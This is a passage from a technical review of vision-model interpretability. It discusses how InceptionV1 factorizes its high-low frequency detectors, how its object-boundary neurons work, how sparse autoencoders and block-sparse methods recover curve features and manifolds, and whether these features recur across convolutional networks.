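This neat answer isn't quite the only one. If you change the first column of $C$ from (2, 0) to (3, 1), the product stays the same, because the extra 1 in each factor cancels. The first neuron would then seem to belong partly to both factors. You can prevent this by listing excitation and inhibition in separate rows and keeping every number non-negative, so that nothing can cancel:

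$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&2&1\\0&0&2&1\\2&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here the top two rows are excitation on the left and right, and the bottom two are inhibition on the left and right. This is the only exact solution with two factors, apart from changes to their order and scale. Subtracting the inhibition part of the new $S$ from the excitation part gives back the signed version. The researchers mention treating positive and negative influences separately, which would have the same benefit.

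### The high-frequency and low-frequency factors

Feature visualization works for any weighted combination of neurons, so the researchers applied it to the two factors from the real weights. One, which they named the HF-factor, produced a generic fine pattern, and the other, the LF-factor, produced a generic coarse one.

Both factors draw on many neurons, and no single neuron dominates either one. The five largest contributions range from 0.93 to 0.55 for the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 for the LF-factor. The lower numbers for the LF-factor don't mean that it matters less, because doubling a row of $C$ and halving the matching column of $S$ leaves the product unchanged. The researchers also factorized the linearised connections from conv2d1, one layer further back, and again found a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor.

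In the spatial weights, the LF-factor excites each detector where the HF-factor inhibits it, and inhibits it where the HF-factor excites it. The two patterns are nearly negatives of each other, so the real matrix is close to the rank-one case above, and "fine minus coarse" would describe it almost as accurately as two separate factors. The method used splits the inputs by sign, so the choice of method partly explains why there are exactly two factors. It is more informative that one pair of factors works for detectors of every orientation examined.

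The factorization also doesn't show what the neurons in a factor respond to. It groups inputs that the detectors use in the same way, even if those inputs have different meanings. In an example from *Visualizing Weights*, an object-boundary neuron receives input from high-low frequency detectors facing in both directions. A basic factorization puts both directions into the same factor because the boundary neuron treats them alike. Calling the factors "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" therefore requires evidence from images.

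The researchers made new drawings, each with only one frequency, because the factors themselves don't respond to a boundary. They varied the frequency and rotated the pattern. Rotating the pattern had little effect on either factor's response. Even a perfect frequency detector might be affected somewhat, because the patterns consisted of cosine waves at right angles to each other and so changed slightly when rotated.

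Averaged over all rotations, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones. This is good evidence that the factors don't depend on one particular texture at one angle. But all the drawings used the same kind of pattern, with wavelengths from the full width of the image to a tenth of it, so they don't show how the factors respond to irregular textures such as gravel or feathers. The photographs are better evidence for that.

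The HF-factor has at least one impurity. It also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, as do some of its neurons, including conv2d2:123. The researchers think this might be why the fine side of the feature visualizations contains only those colours. If so, the colours come from the neurons that feed the detectors rather than from a preference for green or magenta objects.

### How far to trust the factors

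The weights in $W$ are expanded weights like those in the curve circuit, so they leave out the non-linear steps between the layers, including the ReLU in the bottleneck and a pooling step that halves the grid. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* calls this kind of linearisation "not a great approximation" of what the model does, but defends it as a guide to how an earlier neuron would affect a later one if the neurons between them were active.

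The bottleneck could also make the factors look cleaner than they are, because a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 convolution is a kind of factorization. The 1×1 weights mix the input neurons into a smaller number of channels, as $C$ does, and the 3×3 weights arrange those channels in space, as $S$ does. The researchers acknowledged that this similarity might partly explain why they recovered the factors so cleanly.

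The bottleneck probably isn't the whole reason. In the design published by Szegedy and colleagues, it has 96 channels, so it limits the weights to 96 independent patterns, far more than two. The researchers also found similar factors in networks without such a bottleneck.

*Visualizing Weights* points out another disadvantage of factors. ReLU acts on individual neurons, and no single neuron computes the whole HF-factor. The factors are also specific to the weights being studied, so connecting this circuit to one with different factors would require translating both back into neurons.

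The researchers did not report how much of the fifteen neurons' weights the two factors reproduce. A direct test would be to replace $W$ with $SC$ in the network and compare the detectors' responses to photographs before and after. This would also show whether the green and magenta preference, the oriented inputs and the many small weights affect these responses much.

*Visualizing Weights* also recommends this method as a quick first look at any convolutional neuron, using three factors shown as red, green and blue. The picture shows whether the weights have any spatial structure, but not what the structure is for. Two factors also account for much of another family of neurons, which respond to colour on one side and black and white on the other. Those neurons seem to use the same arrangement, with a general colour factor in place of the one for fine texture.

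### How mixed3b finds object boundaries

High-low frequency detectors feed into many kinds of neurons in mixed3b, including neurons for bumps, hourglass shapes, lines and curves. One of these mixed3b neurons, 3b:276, compares the texture in the centre of its receptive field with the texture around it, although it also relies on other inputs.

The most important use of high-low frequency detectors seems to be finding where objects end. The researchers ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the overall size (the square root of the sum of squares) of their weights from these detectors. Eight of the top twenty help to detect some kind of boundary. The other twelve are spread over several functions, so boundary detection could be the largest single use, though the researchers' description of it as "by far" the main contribution is strong for eight neurons out of twenty. The ranking also counts excitation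 and inhibition equally, so a high rank doesn't show whether the detectors excite or inhibit a neuron.

Neuron 3b:345 detects vertical boundaries. It has a vertical line of positive weights from high-low frequency detectors that respond to a change between left and right, and it responds largely regardless of which side has the higher frequency. This suits a boundary detector, because the textured object may be on either side. Three other boundary neurons, 3b:376, 3b:368 and 3b:151, also have very similar weights from detectors facing opposite directions.

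ReLU is essential for this. Let $d$ be the amount of fine texture on the left minus the amount on the right. Leaving out biases, a detector for fine texture on the left has an activation of $\max(0,d)$, and its opposite has $\max(0,-d)$. A boundary neuron that adds them with equal weights receives

$$\max(0,d)+\max(0,-d)=|d|$$

So it responds to a difference in either direction. Without ReLU, the two inputs would be $d$ and $-d$, which always sum to zero.

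This cancellation hides the link between texture neurons and boundary neurons in expanded weights. For example, conv2d2:89 strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that excite 3b:345, but its expanded weights to 3b:345 show almost none of this influence. Linear weights adequately describe how mixed3a detects a change in texture in one direction, but not how the next layer combines both directions. *Visualizing Weights* suggests calculating the connection for particular images instead, or looking for the largest effect one neuron could have on the other.

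Besides texture, 3b:345 takes input from neurons that detect edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Some of the strongest weights to object-boundary neurons come from ordinary edge detectors. Combining these clues helps because any one of them can be misleading. A shadow makes an edge within a single surface, and a watermark changes the texture without marking the end of an object. Several clues along the same line are more likely to mark an object boundary than one clue alone.

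High-low frequency detectors can also inhibit later neurons, which gives information about where an object continues. For example, a change in texture along either side of an upright post is evidence for the post, so detectors for left-right changes should excite a post-detecting neuron there. But a change from top to bottom in the middle of the post would suggest that the object has been cut in two, so detectors for that change should inhibit the neuron. The neuron would then respond more strongly to an unbroken post than to two separate pieces.

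The neuron 3b:314, which detects double boundaries, also has weights of this kind. High-low frequency detectors at some angles strongly excite it where a boundary should be, and others strongly inhibit it where the object should continue rather than end at a boundary. Here too, the weights depend on the boundary's angle but not on which side has the fine texture.

A network trained on ImageNet probably learns these clues partly because of how cameras focus. A camera focuses at one distance, so a more distant background is often blurred while the main object is sharp. Entezari and Bair point out that many categories in such collections, including birds and insects, are full of photographs like this. In these photographs, a change in blur helps show where the object is and where it ends.

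Training tends to preserve features that help later layers, so the high-low frequency detectors may well have formed because they help detect boundaries. The weights show that boundary neurons use these detectors, but not how much the network depends on them. To find out, you could silence all fifteen detectors and measure how well the boundary neurons still respond, particularly in photographs where the object and background have similar colours and brightness.

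A later layer, mixed4a, has at least four neurons that detect the same kind of change on a larger scale. The fifteen detectors in mixed3b also influence mixed4a indirectly, through the information mixed3b passes on about where objects end and where they are continuous.

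## Curve features spread over several neurons

Studying curve neurons one at a time did not explain the double curve neurons in mixed3b, such as 3b:359, or the gaps between the orientations that the layer's ten curve neurons prefer. Other neurons in the layer were even harder to describe. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that some seem to be developing into detectors of an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

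All of this would make sense if the network spreads its features over combinations of neurons, as the idea of superposition suggests.

### How four neurons can carry six features

Superposition works because the same neurons can form many combinations. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each feature activates two of them. There are six possible pairs, so the layer can carry six features. A curve that bulges left might activate neurons 1 and 2, and a curve that bulges right might activate neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 responds to both curves, so anyone who studied it alone would call it a double curve neuron.

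The layer still distinguishes the two curves. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations of neurons 1 and 2, each either 0 or 1, a later neuron can compute $\max(0,\,a_1+a_2-1)$. This is 1 for the left curve and 0 for the right one.

The drawback is interference. Suppose a texture activates neurons 2 and 4. When it appears with a right curve, all four neurons fire, and the later neuron outputs 1 even though there is no left curve. So superposition works best for sparse features, which are usually absent and therefore rarely occur together.

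### How a sparse autoencoder finds the combinations

A sparse autoencoder is a small model that researchers train on the activity of one layer. Let $x$ be the list of activations at one image position. The autoencoder computes an activation $f_i$ for each of its features and uses these to rebuild $x$:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot x+c_i),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The direction $d_i$ lists how much each neuron contributes to feature $i$. Training adjusts $e_i$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ to minimise the average of

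$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty on active features, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

In the four-neuron example, the left curve gives the activity (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder could rebuild it from two features that each stand for one neuron, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points along both neurons rebuilds the same activity with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder toward directions that match combinations of neurons that often fire together.

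The penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be. If a feature's direction has length 1 and its ideal activation is $a$, minimising $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$ gives $f=a-\lambda/2$.

### New curve features in the gaps

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1 and presented the results at a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. For mixed3a she used only the branch with 3×3 filters, and for mixed3b only the branch with 5×5 filters, reasoning that a feature probably stays in the branch whose filter size suits it best. This is sensible for curves, since mixed3b's curve neurons are all in its 5×5 branch, but it rules out finding features that several branches share. The mixed3b autoencoder had 768 features, eight times the branch's 96 neurons.

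The training data consisted of 5 billion activation lists, counting repeats, from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions show backgrounds and produce little activity, so Gorton sampled strongly active positions more often. The features therefore probably describe strong responses better than the weak ones that left the purity of 3b:379 in doubt.

When Gorton tested the mixed3b features with drawn arcs, some closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps, responding at orientations where no curve neuron did. The layer can therefore represent curves at those orientations even though it has no individual curve neuron for them. The new features also show that the branch contains enough information to separate the two curves of a double curve neuron.

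The autoencoders also split the activity of other neurons into separate features. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise, contributes to features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast, and edges. Neuron 3b:376, one of the object-boundary neurons that use high-low frequency detectors, responds best when there is fur on one side. The autoencoders split its activity into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

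Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and offered these cases as examples. She thought they were representative but did not try to show this systematically.

### Splitting neuron 3b:359

Gorton's most striking example is neuron 3b:359. Of the three features with the largest weights to it, two each detect a single curve and the third detects both curves. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a higher sparsity penalty. The maximum activation of the double feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose.

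A higher penalty normally weakens every feature, but the single-curve features grew, so they must have taken over activity that the double feature had been describing. The four-neuron example shows why. Rebuilding the left curve from a double feature (neuron 1) and a separate feature for neuron 2 incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, compared with $1.41\lambda$ for one left-curve feature, and the difference matters more as $\lambda$ increases.

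The experiment shows that two single-curve features describe the activity of 3b:359 more economically than one double feature. It does not show that later layers treat the two curves separately, and it covers only one neuron and three autoencoders.

### Comparing features across rotations

An ordinary autoencoder does not identify which curve features are rotated versions of each other. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) built this relationship into the training. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to rebuild several sets of activity, usually from different layers or models. Gorton instead used the activity of mixed3b for 32 versions of the same image, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. The crosscoder receives the activity for the original image and is trained to predict the activity at the matching point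 in all 32 versions.

Each feature's direction therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version of the image. Rotating a feature just means rearranging its blocks. To compare features $i$ and $j$, Gorton tried all 32 transformations $g$ and kept the best match:

$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\;\cos\big(d_i,\;g(d_j)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Two curve features with different orientations get a high score because one of the transformations lines them up.

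On a map based on these scores, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah and colleagues had picked out by hand. The cluster for corners and small dents ran from angular shapes to curved ones. An ordinary autoencoder gave less distinct clusters, but Gorton compared its features without rotating them, so some of the improvement may come from the score rather than the training. The agreement is still evidence that the families are more than convenient labels.

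The blocks also show a feature's symmetry without drawn stimuli. The blocks of a line feature matched again after a 180-degree rotation, while those of curve features matched only after a full turn. Gorton also mentioned evidence that the curve features form a manifold, a continuous surface in the layer's activity.

### One surface instead of many detectors

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues develop this idea, arguing that the curve neurons and Gorton's features both divide up a single curve manifold. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the activity it causes follows a closed loop, and each neuron or feature responds along part of that loop. Nick Cammarata, who labelled the photographs for 3b:379, co-wrote the paper.

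A calculation shows why a sparse autoencoder would split a loop among several directions. Suppose the activity for orientation $t$ is the point $(\cos t,\sin t)$ on a circle, and the autoencoder rebuilds each point from one of $N$ evenly spaced directions. The squared error is largest for points halfway between two directions, where it is $\sin^2(180°/N)$ of the point's squared length, so it falls as $N$ grows.

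| Curve features | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 2.4% |
| 40 | 0.6% |

Adding features always reduces an autoencoder's error, so the number of curve features it finds depends partly on its size. The new features in the gaps could be separate things that the network stores, or just finer slices of one loop.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this slicing "tiling" in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They studied it in artificial data and in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where autoencoders typically spread a manifold over more features than it has dimensions. The slices can fall in different places in each training run, which may explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features. Goodfire, the company behind this research, adds in *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* that a group of features can reveal the whole shape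 even though no single feature does.

Fel and colleagues propose a different tool, the block-sparse featurizer. It replaces each single direction with a block of several:

$$x\approx\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

$D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ contains one number for each direction, and $S$ is the small set of active blocks. The version used for curves has directions at right angles to one another and computes $z_g=\gamma\,xD_g^{\top}$, with one learned constant $\gamma$ for all the blocks. It keeps the blocks with the longest $z_g$ and sets the rest to zero. There is no ReLU, so the numbers in $z_g$ can be negative and one block can cover a whole circle.

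The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly a feature is present, and its direction shows the variant, which for curves is the orientation. An ordinary autoencoder is penalized for each active direction, whereas this model only limits the number of active blocks.

One block of 16 directions stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation, while each neuron or autoencoder feature responds to only a small range of orientations. The paper doesn't state which layer of InceptionV1 the block came from or which images the featurizer was trained on, so this result is hard to compare with those for particular layers.

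The block could also hold more than a circle. Ten separate curve neurons would fit inside it, because they span only ten dimensions. If curves formed a continuous manifold, you would expect one block to respond to every orientation, but that result doesn't rule out ten separate detectors.

### What the Fourier modes show

Any response that repeats every 360 degrees is a sum of waves, called Fourier modes. Mode 1 completes one cycle as the curve makes a full turn, mode 2 completes two, and so on. Fel and colleagues found that the first three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in the block's output. If the manifold were a plain circle, mode 1 would account for all of it.

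They checked that modes 2 and 3 were not an artifact of the method. They kept mode 1 of the real input, replaced the rest with random noise of the same total strength, and ran the result through the same block. Each higher mode then carried about 0.04%, hundreds of times less than in the real response.

This rules out noise, but separate curve neurons would produce the same modes. Suppose each neuron has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) tuning curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, in radians. The share of the variation in mode $\omega$ is then proportional to

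$$e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2}$$

wherever the neurons have their peaks, so gaps in the family make no difference. The last column below uses a standard deviation of 20 degrees, chosen to fit the measurements.

| Mode | Repeats every | Raw response of the network | Output of the block | Bell-shaped neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 43.6% | 58.9% | 43% |
| 2 | 180° | 25.9% | 18.3% | 30% |
| 3 | 120° | 16.8% | 12.0% | 16% |
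| 4 | 90° | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7% |

The match with the raw response is close, and the tuning width is realistic. Such a neuron's response falls to 8% of its maximum at 45 degrees from its peak, and the photographs that barely activated 3b:379 included curves about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. The higher modes are real, but a row of ordinary curve neurons is enough to explain them.

The table also suggests that the block misses part of the response. Its output is a projection of the layer's activity multiplied by a constant, and a projection can't strengthen any mode relative to the original. Even if the block kept all of mode 1, it would hold at most 43.6/58.9, or 74%, of the variation in the raw response. At least a quarter of the variation must lie outside the block, so the claim that it reconstructs the whole curve manifold is exaggerated.

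Higher modes make nearby orientations easier to tell apart. If mode $\omega$ carries a share $p_\omega$, the average similarity between the activity for two curves an angle $\Delta$ apart is

$$\sum_\omega p_\omega\cos(\omega\Delta)$$

The similarity reaches zero at 90 degrees with mode 1 alone, and at about 50 degrees with the four modes measured in the raw response.

### How the second mode can produce an echo

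Mode 2 could explain the echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a. Fel and colleagues interpret neurons whose responses repeat every 180 degrees as reading mode 2. A simple tuning function shows how this could work:

$$r(t)=\max(0,\;a\cos t+b\cos 2t-c)$$

Here $t$ is the angle from the preferred orientation, $a$ and $b$ are the weights on the first two modes, and $c$ is a threshold. At 180 degrees, $\cos t$ is −1 but $\cos 2t$ is back to 1, so the neuron has an echo whenever $b$ is greater than $a+c$.

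| Angle from preferred orientation | $a=1,\;b=2,\;c=0.5$ | $a=2,\;b=1,\;c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 45° | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 135° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 0.5 | 0 |

Both neurons have the same peak, but only the one that relies more on mode 2 has an echo. If $a$ were zero, the two peaks would be equal, as for a line detector. A neuron with two peaks could also look like a double curve neuron, so superposition isn't the only possible explanation for those. The angle between the two preferred curves would help distinguish the explanations, because mode 2 alone gives peaks 180 degrees apart and mode 3 alone gives peaks 120 degrees apart.

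This account fits the weights of the curve circuit. If an early curve neuron responds as $f(t)$ and its opposite as $f(t+180°)$, a later neuron that gives them equal and opposite weights receives $f(t)-f(t+180°)$. Mode 2 is the same in both terms and cancels, while mode 1 doubles. Inhibition from opposing curves therefore removes the part of the signal that causes the echo. The ReLU can bring mode 2 back without an echo, because any narrow peak contains it, so finding mode 2 in a layer does not prove that its neurons have echoes.

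Limited space may explain why early layers have echoes. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The model represents the count along a curved path that mostly fits in six dimensions. Activity is similar for nearby counts, opposed for more distant ones, and slightly similar again for counts still further apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing" and show that it also appears when they squeeze an ideal circle of points into five dimensions.

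Five dimensions can hold a constant and the first two modes. If these have equal weight in each dimension, the similarity between points an angle $\Delta$ apart is proportional to $1+2\cos\Delta+2\cos 2\Delta$. This expression equals 5 at zero degrees, about −1.2 at 108 degrees, and 1 at 180 degrees, so the similarity rises again on the opposite side to a fifth of its peak. It is an open question whether conv2d2 and mixed3a have so few dimensions for curves.

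### Can an experiment separate the two accounts?

For now, whether curve features appear as separate detectors or a continuous loop depends largely on the method. A sparse autoencoder can only return single directions, so it will represent a continuous loop as a set of detectors. A block-sparse featurizer treats all directions within a block alike, so it can't show whether some orientations are special. Fel and colleagues found that their featurizers explained 93–97% of the variance in artificial manifolds, compared with 53% for a sparse autoencoder. But they made the data by adding manifolds together, which is the structure that block-sparse featurizers assume.

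InceptionV1 applies ReLU to each neuron separately, so the curve neurons' preferred orientations are not an arbitrary division of the loop. They affect what the layer computes, even if the layer as a whole represents orientation continuously. Describing neurons as reading from a manifold in their own layer is also a little misleading, because the manifold consists of their activity and only neurons in later layers can read it.

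You could train many autoencoders of different sizes and see whether the curve features keep the same preferred orientations. Separate features should keep them, while slices of a continuous loop could shift and become more numerous. However, Gurnee and colleagues found much the same character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, although the count follows a continuous path, so stable features would not rule out a manifold. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as dual, meaning that you can describe the same activity as a few active features or as a position on a curve. The drawback of describing it as separate features is that this breaks one simple operation into many small interactions.

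Interventions could provide stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity that represents the character count with the average for a different count, and this changed where the model broke the line. The model therefore uses that part of its activity. Fel and colleagues changed the activity of blocks in SDXL, an image generator, and obtained different versions of objects such as pretzels, but they did not intervene on the curve block in InceptionV1.

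Replacing the activity for a curve at 90 degrees with the activity for one at 110 degrees might not settle the matter, even if the circle neurons in mixed4a responded accordingly. Both accounts predict this result, because both can describe the activity that real curves cause. They differ over activity that no real curve causes. Bhalla and colleagues argue that strengthening a single feature often works poorly because it pushes the activity off the manifold. To test this for curves, you could strengthen one autoencoder feature, then instead move the activity the same distance along the loop, and compare how the neurons in mixed4a respond. If only movement along the loop produced responses like those to real curves, that would favour the manifold. If strengthening one feature worked just as well, there would be little reason to prefer the manifold to a list of separate curve features.

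## The same neurons in other convolutional networks

Almost all the evidence so far comes from a single training run of one network. Olah and colleagues suggested that if the same features form in most vision networks, researchers could catalogue them in a kind of periodic table and use it for every new model. Otherwise, researchers would have to study a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

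"The same neurons" can mean three different things, each harder to show than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Shown for curve detectors | Shown for high-low frequency detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar neurons exist in other networks | The tests used on InceptionV1, repeated on each network | Examples from three other networks | Examples from four other networks |
| They form whole families | Tuning curves for every member, covering all orientations | No tuning curves | Stated, but without tuning curves |
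| Similar weights build them | Matching features in several layers, with the same weight patterns between them | No weights | Two factors in three other networks |

The last two columns cover only the Distill thread. The evidence is better for high-low frequency detectors than for curve detectors, even though high-low frequency detectors were unexpected.

### Examples from other networks

Olah and colleagues showed both kinds of detector from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 alongside those from InceptionV1. These networks have quite different designs. VGG19 is a plain stack of small filters, while ResNetV2-50 has shortcuts that carry activity past some layers. The researchers also reported that a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in networks trained on the scene photographs of Places365, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet.

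They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they hadn't spent enough time on comparisons to give confident answers. They suspected universality was true but didn't know whether these low-level features were typical or exceptional.

The researchers planned three articles on curve detectors, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits and a fuller comparison between models. The Distill thread lists nine articles, including the first two on curves but not the third, so it seems the comparison never appeared there. The claim about curve detectors therefore rests on a few displayed neurons and the researchers' report that they found such neurons in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully.

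Curve detectors in many networks also respond to short lines across the curve, which is called combing. Any network that needs to recognise round objects might learn to detect curves, but it has no obvious reason to respond to these lines too. Combing therefore makes the report of similar neurons in other networks more convincing. It suggests that the detectors work in a similar way, though it could also reflect something common in photographs.

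### High-low frequency detectors at similar depths

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* compares individual neurons from three other networks with their closest counterparts in InceptionV1. It gives each layer's depth as its index divided by the number of layers.

| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

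The percentages are approximate. AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so moving the detectors by one layer would change its figure by more than 12 percentage points. The figure for InceptionV1 fits a count in which mixed3a is the fourth of 12 blocks, but if you count the network's 22 layers with weights, mixed3a ends at the fifth, which is 23%. The safer conclusion is that the detectors appear early in all four networks, but after the first layer. This is expected, since a detector needs input that already distinguishes fine texture from coarse.

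*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) provides a separate check using probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise a concept from a layer's activations. Probes for the contrast between high and low frequency were most accurate in intermediate layers and much less accurate in the earliest and latest layers, while probes for snakes kept improving with depth. Because a probe can combine many neurons, these results show where the information is available but not whether single neurons carry it.

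*High-Low Frequency Detectors* says that the detectors in each network form a family covering the full 360 degrees, with slightly different preferred orientations, but it gives tuning curves only for InceptionV1. In an AlexNet trained on Places, it names three "candidate" detectors, for changes in frequency from left to right, upwards and downwards. These three are promising but don't yet amount to such a family.

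The weights provide stronger evidence. Factorizing the detectors' weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor in each network, and the two factors again had nearly opposite spatial weights. All three networks therefore seem to build the detectors the way InceptionV1 does.

The networks share the final step of the circuit, but the earlier steps can't all be the same, because the two factors consist of first-layer neurons in AlexNet and third-layer neurons in InceptionV1.

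### Why correlated neurons may detect different things

Researchers can compare networks on a larger scale by showing two networks the same photographs and looking for pairs of neurons whose activations correlate. Olah and colleagues considered such studies highly suggestive but not conclusive, because a detector of fur texture and a sophisticated detector of dogs' bodies could be highly correlated even though they detect different things.

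Suppose a dog detector fires for the 10% of photographs that contain a dog. A fur detector fires for the same photographs and for another 2% that show other furry things. If each activation is either 0 or 1, the correlation is

$$\frac{0.10-0.10\times0.12}{\sqrt{0.10\times0.90\times0.12\times0.88}}\approx 0.90$$

The neurons would respond differently to a picture of a fur coat, but a researcher who saw only this number would probably call them equivalent. The same mistake could happen with a curve detector and a neuron that responds to a texture often found on round objects, so matched neurons also need tests with drawn stimuli.

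A low correlation can mislead too, because two networks may divide the same range of orientations differently. Suppose two curve neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and their preferred orientations differ by $\delta$. If curves of all orientations are equally common but most image positions contain none, the correlation is roughly

$$e^{-\delta^2/4\sigma^2}$$

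If the tuning width is 20 degrees, neurons with preferred orientations 18 degrees apart would have a correlation of about 0.8, and those 36 degrees apart only about 0.45. If one network has no curve neuron near a particular orientation, another network's neuron at that orientation could therefore lack a close match, even though both networks detect curves.

### Four networks that differ only in their starting weights

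In an early study of this kind, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet, starting each from different random weights. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%, but networks with similar accuracy can still have different neurons.

Li and colleagues recorded every channel's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set and calculated the correlations between channels in the same layer of different networks. They then paired the channels in two ways. The first gave each channel its best partner, even if several channels shared that partner. The second required every channel to have a different partner. Some pairs were nearly perfect matches, while other neurons had no close counterpart:

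| Layer | Channels | Share with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

The second layer matters most here because it contains AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors. Entezari and Bair also found their boundary units there, using a different method. Nearly two thirds of the neurons in this layer had a reasonable match in another network, so it is plausible that these detectors form reliably. But Li and colleagues didn't sort the neurons by what they detect, so the detectors could be among the 37% without a match.

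The second way of pairing often produced much worse matches. Li and colleagues suggested that this was because two networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same range of features. If one has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one of the six has to pair with an unrelated neuron. The same would happen if the networks' families of curve neurons differed in size.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in another, with a penalty on the weights so that the sum would include few neurons. In the first two layers, a few neurons worked nearly as well as all of them. Predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. They concluded that these layers represent some features with a single neuron and others with a few neurons together.

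The predictions for conv2 weren't very accurate, though. With the strongest penalty, which pushes the weights towards zero, the error was about 0.5 in every layer. The best predictions had an error of 0.16 in conv1 but 0.34 in conv2. If 0.5 is roughly the error of a useless prediction, the best mapping for conv2 removed only about a third of that error. Either the networks differ substantially in this layer or the mapping was poor. Li and colleagues considered both explanations for the deeper layers, where the predictions were worse.

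These networks shared the same design, images and labels, so the experiment tests only whether features depend on the random starting weights. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, criticise research on this topic for typically using a handful of models, one dataset and one measure of similarity. They made thousands of comparisons between layers across dozens of vision models. This is a much broader test of whether layers are similar, but comparing whole layers can't show which of them contain curve detectors.

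### Shared features in different combinations

Superposition provides another reason for poor matches. Two networks may have the same features but spread them over their neurons differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the correlation. If a neuron in one network carries a single feature and a neuron in the other carries an equal mixture of that feature and $n-1$ unrelated ones, their correlation is

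$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The correlation is 0.58 for a mixture of three features and 0.45 for five, which is below the threshold in the table above. If both neurons are equal mixtures of two features and share one, the correlation is 0.5.

To check that this happens in practice, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of tiny networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The networks in each pair started from different random weights and arranged their shared features differently. The pairs with 16 and 32 neurons were much more similar when compared by sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. The pair with 8 neurons was less similar, perhaps because its two networks had few features in common.

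Longon and colleagues then applied the same method to two copies of ResNet50 trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. Autoencoder features matched better than neurons did in a deep layer, but worse in an intermediate layer. The researchers suggest that features in the intermediate layer are simpler and already fairly well separated, so the autoencoder's errors do more harm than good.

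The intermediate layer is in the second stage of ResNet50, the same stage as ResNetV2-50's high-low frequency detectors. If their explanation is right, single neurons may be a reasonable basis for comparing features at this depth. But the score is an average over the whole layer, so it could hide exceptions such as the double curve neurons Gorton studied in InceptionV1. Longon and colleagues also acknowledge that the autoencoders might construct new features instead of recovering ones the networks share.

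### Networks trained without class labels

*Convergent Learning* varied only the starting weights. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) includes three versions of ResNet50 trained in different ways. One learned from ImageNet's class labels, one (DINO) from the same images without labels, and one (CLIP) from images and text collected from the web. The study compared these with other types of model, including networks that generate images.

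The method runs all the networks on images made by a generator, scales the channels' activation maps to the same size and correlates them position by position. It keeps two neurons as a pair if each is among the other's five best matches. Neurons in different networks count as shared only if the pairs connect them to the same neuron in the generator.

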